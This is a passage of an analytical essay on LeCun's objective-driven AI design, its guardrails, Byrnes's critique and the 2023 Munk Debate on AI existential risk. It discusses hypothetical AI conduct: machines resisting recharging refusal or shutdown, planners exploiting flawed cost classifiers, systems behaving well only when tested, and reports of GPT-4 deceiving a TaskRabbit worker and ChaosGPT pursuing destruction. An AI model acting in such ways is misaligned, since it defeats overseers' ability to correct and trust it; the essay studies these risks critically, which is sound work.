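The perception module estimates the current state of the world from cameras and other sensors. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model, a kind of simulator, predicts the states that would follow. The cost module gives each predicted state a number, which LeCun calls its energy and compares to discomfort. The actor then adjusts the sequence to lower the total energy. Once the total is low enough, the machine carries out the first action or first few actions, takes new sensor readings, and makes a new plan.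 Control engineers have used this method, called model-predictive control, for decades. LeCun's version differs in that the machine learns the world model and part of the cost module from data.

The cost module has two parts, the intrinsic cost and the critic. Engineers write the intrinsic cost, and the machine's learning cannot change it. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, a summary from his employer at the time, lists damage to the machine and "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints" among the things it would measure. The critic learns to predict how much intrinsic cost a state will lead to by comparing past states with the costs that followed them. A robot waiter, for example, might incur an intrinsic cost whenever a glass breaks. After a few accidents, its critic would assign a high cost to a tilted tray before any glass broke.

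For a state *s*, the full cost is

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\,\text{IC}_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\,\text{TC}_j(s)$$

where each *IC* is a term of the intrinsic cost, each *TC* is a term the critic has learned, and *u* and *v* are weights. Another module, the configurator, changes the weights to suit the task. LeCun called it the most mysterious part of the proposal, because he did not know how it would learn to break a complex task into steps.

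LeCun preferred objectives to hand-written behavior because conditions change in ways programmers don't expect, and a machine with an objective can find a new way to meet it. Russell worries about this same flexibility because the machine may find a way that the programmers would have forbidden.

LeCun suggested that the intrinsic cost could include pain, hunger (low energy reserves), instinctive fears, curiosity, and pleasure in human company and praise. He wrote that such machines would "inevitably possess the equivalent of emotions". This departs from his earlier view that nobody would build robots with drives such as hunger and self-preservation. The robot in the 2022 paper has a cost for running low on power and a cost for damage, which together come close to a survival instinct. LeCun could fairly reply that a battery gauge is not much like human hunger and that engineers would decide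 how strong each drive should be, but his reassurance would then depend on how well they choose.

### Keeping half a meter away

In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) divided the system's objectives into a task objective, which measures how far the predicted result is from the goal, and guardrail objectives, immutable terms that ensure safety. The guardrail objectives apply to every predicted state, so a collision halfway through a plan counts against the plan even if the robot reaches its goal.

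Suppose a robot has to carry a tray across a room while staying at least half a meter from people. Its cameras can estimate distances, so engineers can turn the rule into a number. Let *T(a)* be the time in seconds that plan *a* takes, and let *d*<sub>t</sub> be the predicted distance to the nearest person at step *t*. The robot could choose the plan that minimizes

$$F(a) = T(a) + w \sum_t \max(0,\ 0.5 - d_t)$$

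The second part is zero as long as the robot keeps its distance. Otherwise it is the shortfall in meters multiplied by a weight, *w*. Here are three invented routes, each of which passes the person at a single step:

| Route | Time | Closest distance | Total cost if *w* = 5 | If *w* = 20 | If *w* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 10 s | 0.2 m | **11.5** | 16 | 40 |
| Slight curve | 12 s | 0.4 m | 12.5 | **14** | 22 |
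| Wide detour | 18 s | 0.6 m | 18 | 18 | **18** |

With a weight of 100, the robot obeys the rule. But if a sofa is in the way and the detour now takes 60 seconds, the slight curve still has a cost of only 22, so the robot passes 40 centimeters from the person. Engineers could prevent this by raising the weight above 480, but whatever weight they choose, a long enough delay will make the robot break the rule.

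With a hard constraint, the robot instead minimizes *T(a)* using only plans in which every *d*<sub>t</sub> is at least 0.5, and it takes the detour however long it is. If a person walks up to the robot, even standing still breaks the rule and no plan qualifies, so engineers have to add a fallback, such as stopping until the person moves away. Factories already use robots that slow down or stop when someone comes close, so this part of LeCun's claim is ordinary engineering.

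LeCun's equations treat guardrails as penalties, but he has talked about them as if they were constraints. In Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), the transcript of a public conversation with Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, he said the system "can do nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails". That is true if the guardrails are hard constraints. But a system that adds up costs can violate a guardrail to do better at its task, unless the guardrail's weight is so large that no benefit could outweigh it.

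The configurator makes this worse, because it can disable a guardrail by setting its weight to zero. LeCun saw part of the problem and warned that adjusting the intrinsic cost in complicated ways might make the basic drives, including the safety guardrails, hard to control. He suggested that the configurator should only change the weights, but even that seems too much freedom for guardrails. He called them immutable at Harvard, which makes sense only if their weights are fixed too.

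Even a hard constraint applies only to what the world model predicts. If the cameras miss a child behind a chair, the robot can keep half a meter from everyone it knows about and still run into the child. People also move unpredictably. Suppose the slight curve now passes 0.6 meters from a person who has a 10% chance of stepping forward, which would leave only 0.2 meters. LeCun said that planning could use either the average case or the worst case. With a weight of 100 on the 0.3-meter shortfall, the average cost of this route is 12 + 0.1 × 30 = 15, so the robot prefers it to the 18-second detour. The worst-case cost is 12 + 30 = 42, so the robot takes the detour. Planning for the worst case is safer, but on a crowded street, where almost anyone could step in front of the robot, it might never move, so someone has to decide which possibilities are remote enough to ignore.

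The rule can also have unwanted effects. One way to stay half a meter from people is to shut the door to keep them out. If closing the door takes two seconds and the detour takes eight, the formula favors closing it. Engineers can add a rule about doors, but they would still have the familiar problem of blocking unwanted solutions one at a time.

### A rule with nothing to measure

Distance is about the easiest thing to put in a guardrail. "Do not manipulate people" is much harder, because there is no obvious quantity for the cost module to compute. Suppose a health assistant's task is to get a patient to take his blood-pressure pills. Engineers could penalize it for changing his beliefs, but then it could not tell him that his blood pressure was high. They could penalize false statements, but it might still frighten him with true stories about unusually terrible strokes. They could ask him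 later whether he felt manipulated, but people who have been skillfully manipulated often say no.

The engineers seem to need to compare the patient's decision with the one he would have made after a fair presentation of the facts. No sensor can record the second decision, because he never made it. The world model might predict it, but it would need a very good model of the patient's mind, and somebody would still have to define a fair presentation. A machine with a model that good would also be better able to manipulate him.

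Engineers could instead collect examples, ask people to label the manipulative ones, and train a classifier on them. This might work well when nobody is trying to get past the classifier, but a planner searches for whatever scores best. Suppose it considers 10,000 messages, of which 1,000 are manipulative, and the classifier catches 99% of those while letting through every honest message. That leaves 9,010 messages, ten of them manipulative, so one picked at random would be manipulative about 0.1% of the time. But if manipulation works better than honesty, the planner will pick one of the ten every time.

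As a cruder solution, engineers could allow the assistant to say only things that a doctor has approved in advance. This rule is easy to check and would prevent most manipulation, but it would also make the assistant less useful, and its makers would be under commercial pressure to relax it. Replacing a vague rule with a stricter one that a machine can measure is probably the best version of LeCun's proposal, but he also needs to estimate how much usefulness would be lost.

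LeCun does worry about AI's influence on people. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he called the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else". He told Thompson that AI assistants will eventually supply our entire "digital diet", and that people need many different assistants for the same reason they need a diverse press. Having many assistants is a sensible precaution against one company's bias, but it does less to prevent manipulation, since competing assistants could all learn to manipulate their users if that kept people talking.

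### Byrnes's objection

*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) is the most detailed criticism of the design. Steven Byrnes works full time on the safety of AI modeled on the brain, and he shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how advanced AI will work. He thought the design might lead to controllable and kind machines, but only if someone worked out exactly what to put in the intrinsic cost, a hard problem that LeCun had covered only in a few sentence fragments.

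He started with the drives that LeCun did list. A machine with a drive to avoid a low battery has a reason to make sure that people cannot refuse to recharge it. It might sweet-talk them, or arrange to recharge itself without permission. Pain gives it a reason to stop people from hurting it, and curiosity gives it a reason to find interesting things to do without asking. This is the same instrumental convergence argument that Russell made with his coffee example, applied to drives from LeCun's own paper.

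Byrnes argued that removing these three drives would not help much, because a machine may need curiosity to learn anything, and a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell creates similar incentives. He also did not accept that kind treatment would be enough. People who feel hunger, pain and curiosity can still be lovely colleagues, he argued, but most of them also have drives toward kindness, friendship and following norms. A sociopath feels hunger and pain too, but kind treatment does not make him kind.

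So the machine needs something like kindness. LeCun had suggested rewarding it for human company, praise and joy. Byrnes guessed that this might work by having people watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether nearby humans were experiencing joy and whether a human was in pain. Engineers would then train a neural network to predict a weighted average of the scores, freeze the network, and place it inside the intrinsic cost.

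Byrnes's counterexample is a robot that straps people into beds and gives them endless morphine and heroin until they deliriously thank it for keeping the drip on. The people keep the robot company, praise it and appear joyful, and nobody seems to be in pain, so the network gives a very high score. Byrnes did not say that a robot would necessarily do this, but he found no strong reason to expect that it wouldn't do this or something similar.

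Byrnes also makes a more general point, that two learned parts of the design must work in situations unlike any in their training. The frozen network must score scenes that nobody labeled, and the critic must estimate the cost of plans that nobody has tried. The machine's search makes errors in either part more likely to matter, because it looks for low costs, including mistakenly low ones. Byrnes imagined a robot that enjoys films of happy people and starts making its own. It discovers that certain strange textures sharply raise the network's score, and plays them in a loop. Similarly, if the critic wrongly rated a bizarre plan as excellent, the machine would treat the plan as a clever idea.

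Byrnes was criticizing his own reconstruction, as he admitted, and LeCun may have something better in mind. One natural improvement would be to have the machine avoid plans when its predictions are uncertain. But in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview in the journal *Daedalus*, LeCun said that when the outcome of an action is uncertain, a system should take the action, observe the result, and correct its model. He gave the example of babies who drop toys from their highchairs to learn about gravity. This method works well for harmless experiments like these. A guardrail could limit which experiments the machine runs, but it would have to recognize danger in exactly the situations that the machine understands least.

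Byrnes also objected to LeCun's priorities. He wrote that if somebody published a plan to engineer a new intelligent species and gave only a few vague sentences to whether it would care about people, we would stop the rest of the project until someone had solved that problem. Stopping the project goes further than his technical objection requires. LeCun thought that his design might contain flaws nobody could yet see and would take many years to build, which leaves time to work on the intrinsic cost alongside everything else. But Byrnes is right that a gap in the intrinsic cost differs from other gaps. If the world model doesn't work, the machine is useless, whereas a machine with a good world model and a bad intrinsic cost could be very effective at the wrong thing.

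### Submission and empathy

In August 2025 LeCun said more about which guardrails he wanted, in reply to his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton had proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He had told a conference in Las Vegas that keeping humans dominant over AI would not work, because the machines would be much smarter than us and would find ways around our controls. He could think of only one case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother (midian182, *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, TechSpot).

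LeCun answered on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing "a simplified version of what I've been saying for several years". He wanted engineers to hardwire AI so that it could act only to complete the objectives people gave it, subject to guardrails, chiefly submission to humans and empathy. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that he also wanted many simple rules, such as rules against running people over or swinging an arm near them, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

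Hinton and LeCun agreed less than this suggests. Both wanted engineers to build in concern for people, but Hinton had just said that trying to keep AI submissive would fail, and LeCun made submission one of his two main guardrails. A mother does not submit to her baby, since she responds to its cries but also takes scissors away from it. Empathy and submission conflict whenever people ask for something that will hurt them. If a recovering alcoholic orders his household robot to bring whiskey, submission favors bringing it and empathy probably favors refusing. In LeCun's design, the robot's choice would depend on how the two guardrails are weighted, so somebody has to decide how much the man's wishes count against his health. Somebody also has to specify which humans the robot obeys, since the man's wife may have told it to pour the whiskey away.

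The knife rule is much like the half-meter rule, because a robot can measure the speed of its arm and the distance to the nearest person. Submission and empathy are closer to the rule against manipulation. Engineers therefore know best how to write the guardrails at the bottom of LeCun's list, but the hard cases depend on submission and empathy, which are harder for them to write.

LeCun compared hardwired guardrails to the parental instincts that evolved in animals and humans. According to The Decoder, he observed that, as a side effect, people and many other animals also befriend and nurture helpless or cute creatures of other species, including some that they might otherwise eat. He meant this as encouragement, and it does show that an instinct to care can extend well beyond its original object. But it extends unpredictably, since nobody could have inferred from the instinct to protect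 a human baby that people would dote on lambs, or that they would also eat them.

The comparison also reverses the role of evolution in LeCun's argument. In 2019 he found it reassuring that machines had not evolved, but in 2025 he wanted engineers to give machines the kind of instincts that evolution gave parents. These positions are consistent, because a machine could lack bad instincts and still need good ones. But he would not need to make empathy a guardrail if lacking bad instincts were enough to make a machine safe.

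### Safe by construction

LeCun's best argument for his design is that it builds safety into how the machine chooses actions. The companies that make chatbots mostly rely on fine-tuning, which means further training a finished language model on examples of good and bad answers. In the *Daedalus* interview, LeCun said that this becomes ridiculously expensive as the range of questions grows. There are infinitely many possible prompts, and a model can fail on one that its training did not cover. A planner, by contrast, computes its guardrails anew for each plan, so a robot that measures distances can keep half a meter from people in a house it has never entered.

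This is a real advantage, and automatic emergency braking provides some evidence for it. These systems use neural networks of the kind LeCun pioneered. In a discussion with Manyika, he said that they had become mandatory in Europe and had reduced frontal collisions by 40%. The brakes depend on quantities that a car can estimate, such as the distance to the car ahead. Most frontal collisions still happen, however, so a guardrail can be well worth having even though it doesn't guarantee safety.

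The advantage shrinks when the guardrail has to be learned from examples. A classifier trained to recognize manipulation or a lack of empathy will encounter cases that its training did not cover, just as a fine-tuned chatbot encounters unforeseen prompts.

LeCun also told his Harvard audience that language models were "not controllable", and supported this with a formula. If each word has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of *n* words is correct with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>n</sup>. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a thousand-word answer has only a 37% chance of being right. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model can never recover from one, whereas a model that detects a mistake can go back and fix it. Errors also build up when a world model predicts many steps ahead. LeCun's machine handles them by taking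 in new observations after each action or few actions, which is a form of the recovery that his formula leaves out.

Because planning is slow, LeCun's 2022 paper also includes a faster mode in which the machine reacts directly to what it perceives, without planning. The machine first plans a task carefully, then trains a separate network to imitate the result, much as a person learns to drive without thinking about each movement. The fast mode uses neither the world model nor the cost to choose an action. If the guardrails are in the cost, the machine doesn't check an action against them before taking it, so safety again depends on training, because the network must have learned to imitate safe plans accurately. Engineers could add a separate check, such as an automatic brake, but the paper does not describe one.

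LeCun's second answer is that there will be time to test. He told Thompson that human-level AI will not arrive as a single event, and that engineers will start with something at the level of a rat or a cat. They can find out which guardrails fail while the machines are still weak. This approach suits the kitchen-knife rule very well but submission less well, because a machine with a cat's intelligence would not realize that resisting its owner's corrections might help it reach its goal. A guardrail against resistance would not be seriously tested until a machine was intelligent enough to think of resisting.

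The paper also makes the machine's objective harder to correct than LeCun's 2019 remarks about adding new terms suggested. In 2022 he wrote that the intrinsic cost must not be subject to learning "(nor to external modifications)". Taken literally, this would stop the engineers from fixing it. He presumably meant that neither the machine nor an outsider should be able to tamper with it, and that its makers would still install better versions. The machine would then have to let people replace its objective, which is the problem Russell had raised about off switches. The guardrail of submission to humans is presumably meant to solve this, so the makers' ability to correct the machine depends heavily on that guardrail working.

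LeCun's support for open-source AI creates a further difficulty, because anyone who can modify the software can also delete the guardrails, even if the AI itself cannot change them. He argues, reasonably, that open software is safer because more people can inspect it, and that researchers can study a model's safety better if they can run and modify it themselves.

### The comparison with aircraft

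LeCun's best-known analogy is with air travel. He told Thompson that the chance of some AI system doing something dangerous to at least some people is about the same as the chance that your next jetliner will blow up. Engineers made jet engines reliable over decades, and he expected the same of AI. He thought somebody would first find a design that makes safety possible, and others would then work out the details.

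This compares two different probabilities. The chance that a particular flight will crash is tiny, but the chance that some flight will crash this year is high, because airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year. The chance that *some* AI system will harm *someone* is of the second kind. midian182's article on the exchange with Hinton lists several cases that had already happened, including a man who developed a rare psychiatric disorder after following a chatbot's advice about his diet. LeCun was talking about future objective-driven systems, and he would say that chatbots are a poor guide to them. Still, he would do better to claim that each use of such a system will be very safe, because that is what the comparison with a single flight supports.

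Thompson raised a different objection, that aviation is one of the most heavily regulated industries and AI is hardly regulated. LeCun answered that AI for medical diagnosis or driving assistance must also pass careful tests and get government approval. Chatbots do not, he said, because the risk of major harm from them is small. His answer is fair for medical devices, but general-purpose AI can move from harmless tasks to dangerous ones without anybody building a new product, so we can infer little about it from the approval of an X-ray scanner.

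Aircraft makers also know what they are trying to prevent. Everyone can agree that an engine that explodes has failed. With submission and empathy, people would first have to agree on what counts as a failure and then find a way to detect it.

LeCun conceded most of this in the same conversation. He said that designing objectives and guardrails to keep a system from doing dangerous things was "not a solved problem", and that he did not want to minimize its complexity, but that it was "not an infeasible problem either". In 2019 he had called the dangerous behaviors easily avoidable, whereas by 2025 he said researchers did not yet know how to avoid them, though he still expected the researchers to succeed.

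### Should AI have goals at all?

In 2025 Bengio, who had tried to mediate between LeCun and Russell in 2019, proposed a different approach called Scientist AI. The system would explain the world and answer questions about it, with estimates of its own uncertainty, but would have no goals and take no actions. Bengio considered goals the main source of the danger, whereas LeCun thinks they make a machine controllable. LeCun complained to Thompson that language models "really don't have any objectives" apart from a prompt, which he called a very weak specification.

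Bengio wants to keep perception and the world model from LeCun's diagram and leave out the actor and the cost. This would remove the intrinsic cost that Byrnes criticized, along with any incentive it creates to avoid shutdown. But a machine that predicts well is easy to turn into one that plans. A user can ask what would happen after each of a thousand possible actions and carry out the one with the best predicted result, or write a short program that does this automatically. So while LeCun's proposal depends on people getting the cost right, Bengio's depends on people leaving the actor out, even though a machine that acts is often more useful than one that only answers questions.

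Bengio also suggested using such a system as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the probability was too high. The threshold would be a constraint, so a plan's benefits could not offset a high probability of harm. Somebody would still have to define harm, and the other AI could still search for actions that the guardrail misjudged.

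### What the design has shown so far

Engineers have built parts of LeCun's design. In June 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, a world model trained mainly on video, and its researchers used it to plan simple movements for robot arms. The planner compared predicted results with a picture of the goal, so the demonstration tested the task objective, but not whether a robot would obey a rule about people when breaking it would be quicker.

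LeCun has since left Meta and become executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. In the *Daedalus* interview, he said he was devoting all his efforts to systems that learn abstract representations and make predictions with them. He described planning much as he had in 2022, as a search for actions that lead to a desired state. His paper and lecture had only proposed guardrails, and in the interview he did not mention them or report any results from AMI Labs.

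In the interview, LeCun said that an intelligent machine needs one component to search for solutions and another to check whether a proposed solution is any good, such as whether it fits an equation or is the shortest path between cities. Early AI researchers failed at search because the number of possibilities grows so fast. Guardrails are easier to build in this respect, because a machine can check the plan it is about to carry out without searching every possible plan. But it still needs a component that can do the checking, and that component is missing for manipulation and empathy.

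When LeCun was asked whether AI would one day do science by itself, he compared researchers and their AI systems to a PhD advisor and a student, except that the student is supposed to become independent. Even if the systems become better scientists than us, he said, "we will still be their boss", because we will decide what they work on. People do manage employees who are cleverer than they are, but those employees usually share most of their boss's values, need their salaries, and can be sued or imprisoned. LeCun's machines would have only the objectives and guardrails that engineers gave them.

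## The 2023 Munk Debate: would anyone build a dangerous system?

In 2019 LeCun had said that only stupid or incompetent people would leave out safeguards. At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, he defended the broader claim that "if it's dangerous, we won't build it." His debating partner, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, argued that a truly intelligent machine would have too much common sense to pursue a goal in absurd ways. Earlier that month, the investor Marc Andreessen had published an essay denying that AI could have goals.

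### The motion and the votes

The Munk Debates, a Canadian public debate series, held the event on 22 June 2023. The motion was "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat." Bengio argued for it with Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. LeCun and Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it.

Rudyard Griffiths, the moderator, interviewed all four debaters beforehand. Tegmark told him that AI could wipe people out in three ways. It might relentlessly pursue a goal that did not match ours, someone might order it to kill, or companies and countries might hand it their decisions one by one because those that refused would lose to competitors. Bengio stressed that many people would have easy access to powerful AI, and that some would misuse it or give it careless instructions.

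Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023). Asked separately, 92% of them said they might change their minds. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organizers asked people to vote by email. They first showed a result of 61% to 39%, and their later tally was 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists this as a three-point swing and a win for the skeptics, while Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* gives them a gain of 4%.

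So LeCun and Mitchell won under the rules, although nearly two thirds of the voters still disagreed with them. Munk Debates (2023) said in a notice that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but 3% was the net swing, which doesn't show how many people changed their minds. If 10% had moved toward the skeptics and 7% had moved away, the swing would have been the same. It is also unclear how many people answered the email, so the change could be noise.

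The vote also combined very different reasons for saying no. LeCun thought superhuman AI was possible and that engineers would make it safe. Mitchell thought it was too far off to take seriously. *Munk Debate on AI*, a later commentary, expresses the wish that the second skeptic had defended LeCun's view instead. The motion also did not specify whether voters should count future safety work. LeCun expected that work to succeed and saw this as a reason to vote no, while Bengio saw the need for it as a reason to vote yes.

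### What LeCun's claim requires

LeCun had also said in Paris a week earlier that people don't build a system once they realize it is unsafe. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reported that he called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". He told Griffiths that making AI safe was "just another engineering problem", like making turbojets safe. If AI couldn't be made safe, he said, "we're just not going to build it".

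The claim that nobody would build a dangerous system is therefore a fallback for the engineering claim. On this view, engineers will make AI safe if they can and stop if they can't. But they might also build an unsafe system, either believing it is safe or knowing it isn't. To rule out both possibilities, LeCun has to assume that developers can recognize the danger in advance, that they gain nothing by ignoring it, and that every developer capable of building such a system is careful.

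His evidence was that people had abandoned dangerous technologies before. He told Griffiths that in the 1950s there were serious proposals for nuclear-powered cars and for Project Orion, a nuclear-powered rocket, and that all of them stopped because the danger was too great. These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because nobody had a reactor small and light enough for a family car, and Orion, which was to be propelled by a series of nuclear explosions, conflicted with the 1963 treaty that banned such explosions in the atmosphere and in space. In the same years, the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. Both knew the weapons were dangerous but built them because each feared the other.

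### Recognizing the danger in advance

LeCun defends this premise by arguing, as he later did to Thompson, that people will build human-level AI step by step and can test weaker systems first. They can run these systems in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and switch them off if anything goes wrong. Such testing should catch many faults, but it would miss any that appear only later.

Testing gives only limited evidence about rare faults. If a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a dangerous failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about three times in 10,000. If people then use it a billion times a day, it could still fail up to about 300,000 times a day. Even this limit holds only if the tests resemble real use. A system that behaved well only when it detected a test would pass all 10,000, and the result would be no evidence of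 how it behaved afterwards.

LeCun conceded in the same interview that very large language models have "properties that are somewhat unexpected", though not entirely surprising. He also said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking for safe turbojets in 1930, since nobody had invented the design yet. Ynetnews' *'Trust me, I'm an AI expert'* criticized his conclusion that people should wait for a design before preparing. He was right that engineers cannot test a machine that does not exist. But without knowing what the machine will be like, they also cannot know how easy its faults will be to find, so his confidence that developers will find them is hard to justify.

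The debate was evidence against this premise. LeCun and Bengio had shared a Turing Award for work on the same technology, yet they disagreed about whether its development was dangerous. LeCun called systems like ChatGPT "intrinsically unsafe", at least if scaling them up could make them as intelligent as people, which he doubted. He predicted that they would disappear within five years, replaced by more controllable designs. His deadline is June 2028, but in late 2026 companies were still building their most capable systems around language models. Many of their developers disagree with him about which systems are unsafe, and developers who see no danger in a system have no reason to stop building it.

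In *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all*, Gans offered a different reason to expect some warning. He argued that a superintelligent machine planning to improve itself would face the same alignment problem as its makers, since its successor might compete with it or act in ways it could not foresee. It would therefore stop, or at least go slowly until it had solved the problem. But this gives humans more time only if the machine also finds the problem difficult, and a machine that can inspect and copy its own code might find it easier than we do.

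Gans firmly opposed the motion before and after the debate, but he wrote that LeCun had made him "very nervous" about trusting scientists to work out the problems.

### What a developer gains

LeCun told Griffiths that nobody will want a dangerous machine, so only people with bad intentions have a reason to build one. This is plausible when the danger falls on the customer, since nobody wants to board a jet that might explode. But customers have much less reason to avoid a machine that works well for them and puts everyone else at risk.

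Competition makes this worse. Suppose two companies could each release a system that would bring in 6 units of profit and would have a 5% chance of causing a disaster. A disaster would cost each company 100 units, whoever caused it. If both release, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.75%. The first company's expected results are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds back** | 0 | −5 |
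| **Company releases** | +1 | −3.75 |

The company does better by releasing, whether or not its rival releases, and the rival is in the same position. Both therefore release and get −3.75 each, when they would each get 0 if both held back. This happens even though neither has bad intentions and both know exactly how dangerous the system is.

These numbers are invented, and if the profit were 4 instead of 6, both companies would hold back. Governments can also change the incentives through fines, bans or licensing. Tegmark's own examples show that restraint is possible. He told Griffiths that biologists had helped get biological weapons banned and had given up human cloning, and that drug companies must persuade regulators that a medicine is safe before they can sell it. He wanted similar rules for AI. If such rules existed and worked, LeCun's prediction might well come true, but only because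 people who did not rely on developers to restrain themselves had changed the law.

Tegmark's worry about competition also covers a case that LeCun's claim does not. A company might replace its chief executive with an AI because its rivals have done so, and that AI might obey its owners perfectly. People could gradually lose control of their economies, armies and governments in this way even if no single developer had built a dangerous system. Mitchell answered that she saw no evidence that AI would become capable and autonomous enough for this in the near future. Her objection, like Ng's remark about Mars, is about timing.

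### Careless and malicious developers

LeCun's last premise has to hold for every capable developer. If there are *n* of them, and each independently has a probability *p* of building a dangerous system, the chance that at least one will do so is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each developer independently has a 5% chance of building a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is about 14% with three developers and 64% with twenty. LeCun could fairly reply that only a few companies can afford to build the most capable systems. But costs tend to fall, and a developer that publishes its model lets everyone who downloads it make their own decisions about safety.

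Careful developers could still build a dangerous system. Suppose all twenty honestly try to estimate the danger, and each will build the system only if it seems safe. Their estimates will differ, and the one who most underestimates the danger will build it. Bostrom and others call this the unilateralist's curse.

LeCun had made an exception for people with bad intentions, but he told Griffiths that good people are more numerous and better funded, so they will have more powerful AI. He gave the example of social media companies, which use AI to remove terrorist propaganda and hate speech. This has been a real success, but a filter can miss 5% of such posts and still work fairly well, while a defense against engineered plagues would fail if it missed 5% of them. Better AI helps defenders most when they can survive a few failures and learn from them.

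Mitchell considered the malicious user the only plausible route to an existential threat, but she did not believe in it either. In her view, complex societies are resilient as well as fragile, and an attacker would have to get through many layers of institutions and technology. Her argument shifts part of the burden of proof back to Tegmark, because killing many people is much easier than killing everyone or preventing civilization from ever recovering. Unlike the other answers, it does not rely on anyone's good behavior, but it would weaken if AI gave would-be attackers expertise they now lack, because it depends on the limits of their abilities.

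### ChaosGPT

In April 2023, about ten weeks before the debate, an anonymous user set up a program called ChaosGPT and gave it five goals, including destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. The program used Auto-GPT, free software that lets a language model work through a task in steps. The model proposes an action, such as a web search, and the software carries it out and returns the result so the model can propose the next one.

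ChaosGPT did no damage. It searched for the most destructive weapons and posted on Twitter about one it found, the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet hydrogen bomb tested in 1961. It also tried to recruit another AI agent, which refused to help with anything violent.

If LeCun's claim is that nobody would give a machine a terrible objective, ChaosGPT refutes it. The user presumably gave it that objective as a joke or a stunt, but a more capable machine could act on a joke as effectively as on a serious order. The case also shows that someone other than a system's developers can give it a goal, and that person may be careless even if every developer is careful. OpenAI had built the language model, other programmers had written Auto-GPT, and the user only had to type a few lines.

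ChaosGPT does not show that anyone would build a *dangerous* system. Its creator may have felt free to try it because it was so weak, and might have acted differently with a machine that could succeed. The AI also did not invent its goals, resist being switched off, or come close to carrying out its plan. The other agent's refusal slightly supports the engineering claim, since training had apparently taught it to turn down such requests. But one user's experiment cannot show how often such safeguards will work.

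### Mitchell's common-sense argument

Mitchell had been making her main argument for several years. In October 2019 Russell asked in *The New York Times* what would happen if a superintelligent climate-control system, told to restore carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level, decided to reduce the human population to zero. Later that month Mitchell replied in the same newspaper that it made no sense to imagine a machine surpassing us in every way yet lacking the common sense to see that we did not want this. She also argued that human intelligence is tightly integrated, so reasoning cannot easily be separated from emotions, desires and a sense of self.

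Melanie Mitchell and Stuart Russell debated the question on the Munk Debates podcast in 2021. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, she said that a machine that could not understand what we mean by incomplete instructions would not deserve to be called truly intelligent. In 2023, according to Video Highlight's summary, *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, she called the idea of a superintelligent machine without this understanding a fallacy of dumb superintelligence. She added that it would make no sense to give unchecked autonomy and resources to a machine that lacked such basic understanding.

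Mitchell argues, in effect, that a machine with common sense will not do anything absurd in pursuit of its goal, and that nobody should give power to a machine without it. The second half is good advice, but people do not always follow it. Within weeks of GPT-4's release, Auto-GPT's users gave language models internet access and let them choose their own next steps, at a time when Mitchell herself thought these models lacked basic knowledge of the world.

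The first half has the same problem as Pinker's version of the argument, because a system can understand an intention without wanting to carry it out. But Mitchell identifies a practical limit on the orthogonality thesis, because companies build only a tiny fraction of the possible systems. Customers have little use for an assistant that follows every request literally, with disastrous results, and its makers will notice the problem early. Developers therefore have strong reasons to train systems that work out what people mean, and the human writing they train on is full of examples. We should expect brilliant machines that misread simple instructions to be rarer among the systems people actually build than among all those the thesis allows.

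This makes Russell's climate machine less likely, at least if it takes its goal from an ordinary request. The argument is much less reassuring about a system that has learned some other goal in training. Common sense does not help with ChaosGPT either, because its user explicitly told it to destroy humanity. A machine might realize that he was joking, but a serious attacker would mean it.

Mitchell also argued that current systems "don't want anything" and have no agency of their own. As an example, she told Griffiths about a *New York Times* report that GPT-4 had hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and had lied to the worker by claiming to be visually impaired. Mitchell looked into the story and found that a human had guided the model with prompts, suggested using the job site TaskRabbit, and typed everything in because GPT-4 could not use the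 web.

This usefully corrected a story that many people had taken as a sign of independent scheming. But it shows more about how GPT-4 was connected at the time than about future systems. Auto-GPT soon replaced much of the human's part with ordinary software, which could pass a model's suggestions to a web browser without having any desires.

LeCun's and Mitchell's arguments also don't fit together well. If intelligence reliably brought common sense and good behavior, engineers would not need to do the arduous safety work that LeCun told Griffiths was coming. LeCun repeated his old point about orangutans, but added that "we're going to build machines to be subservient to us". In his account, engineers would have to do part of the work of making future machines harmless.

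### Andreessen's essay

Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, made no such allowance in his essay "Why AI Will Save the World", published on 6 June 2023. He argued that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity is a category error, because AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He wrote that AI will no more come to life than a toaster will. In his view, it has no wants or goals because it is not alive and evolution has not prepared it to fight for survival.

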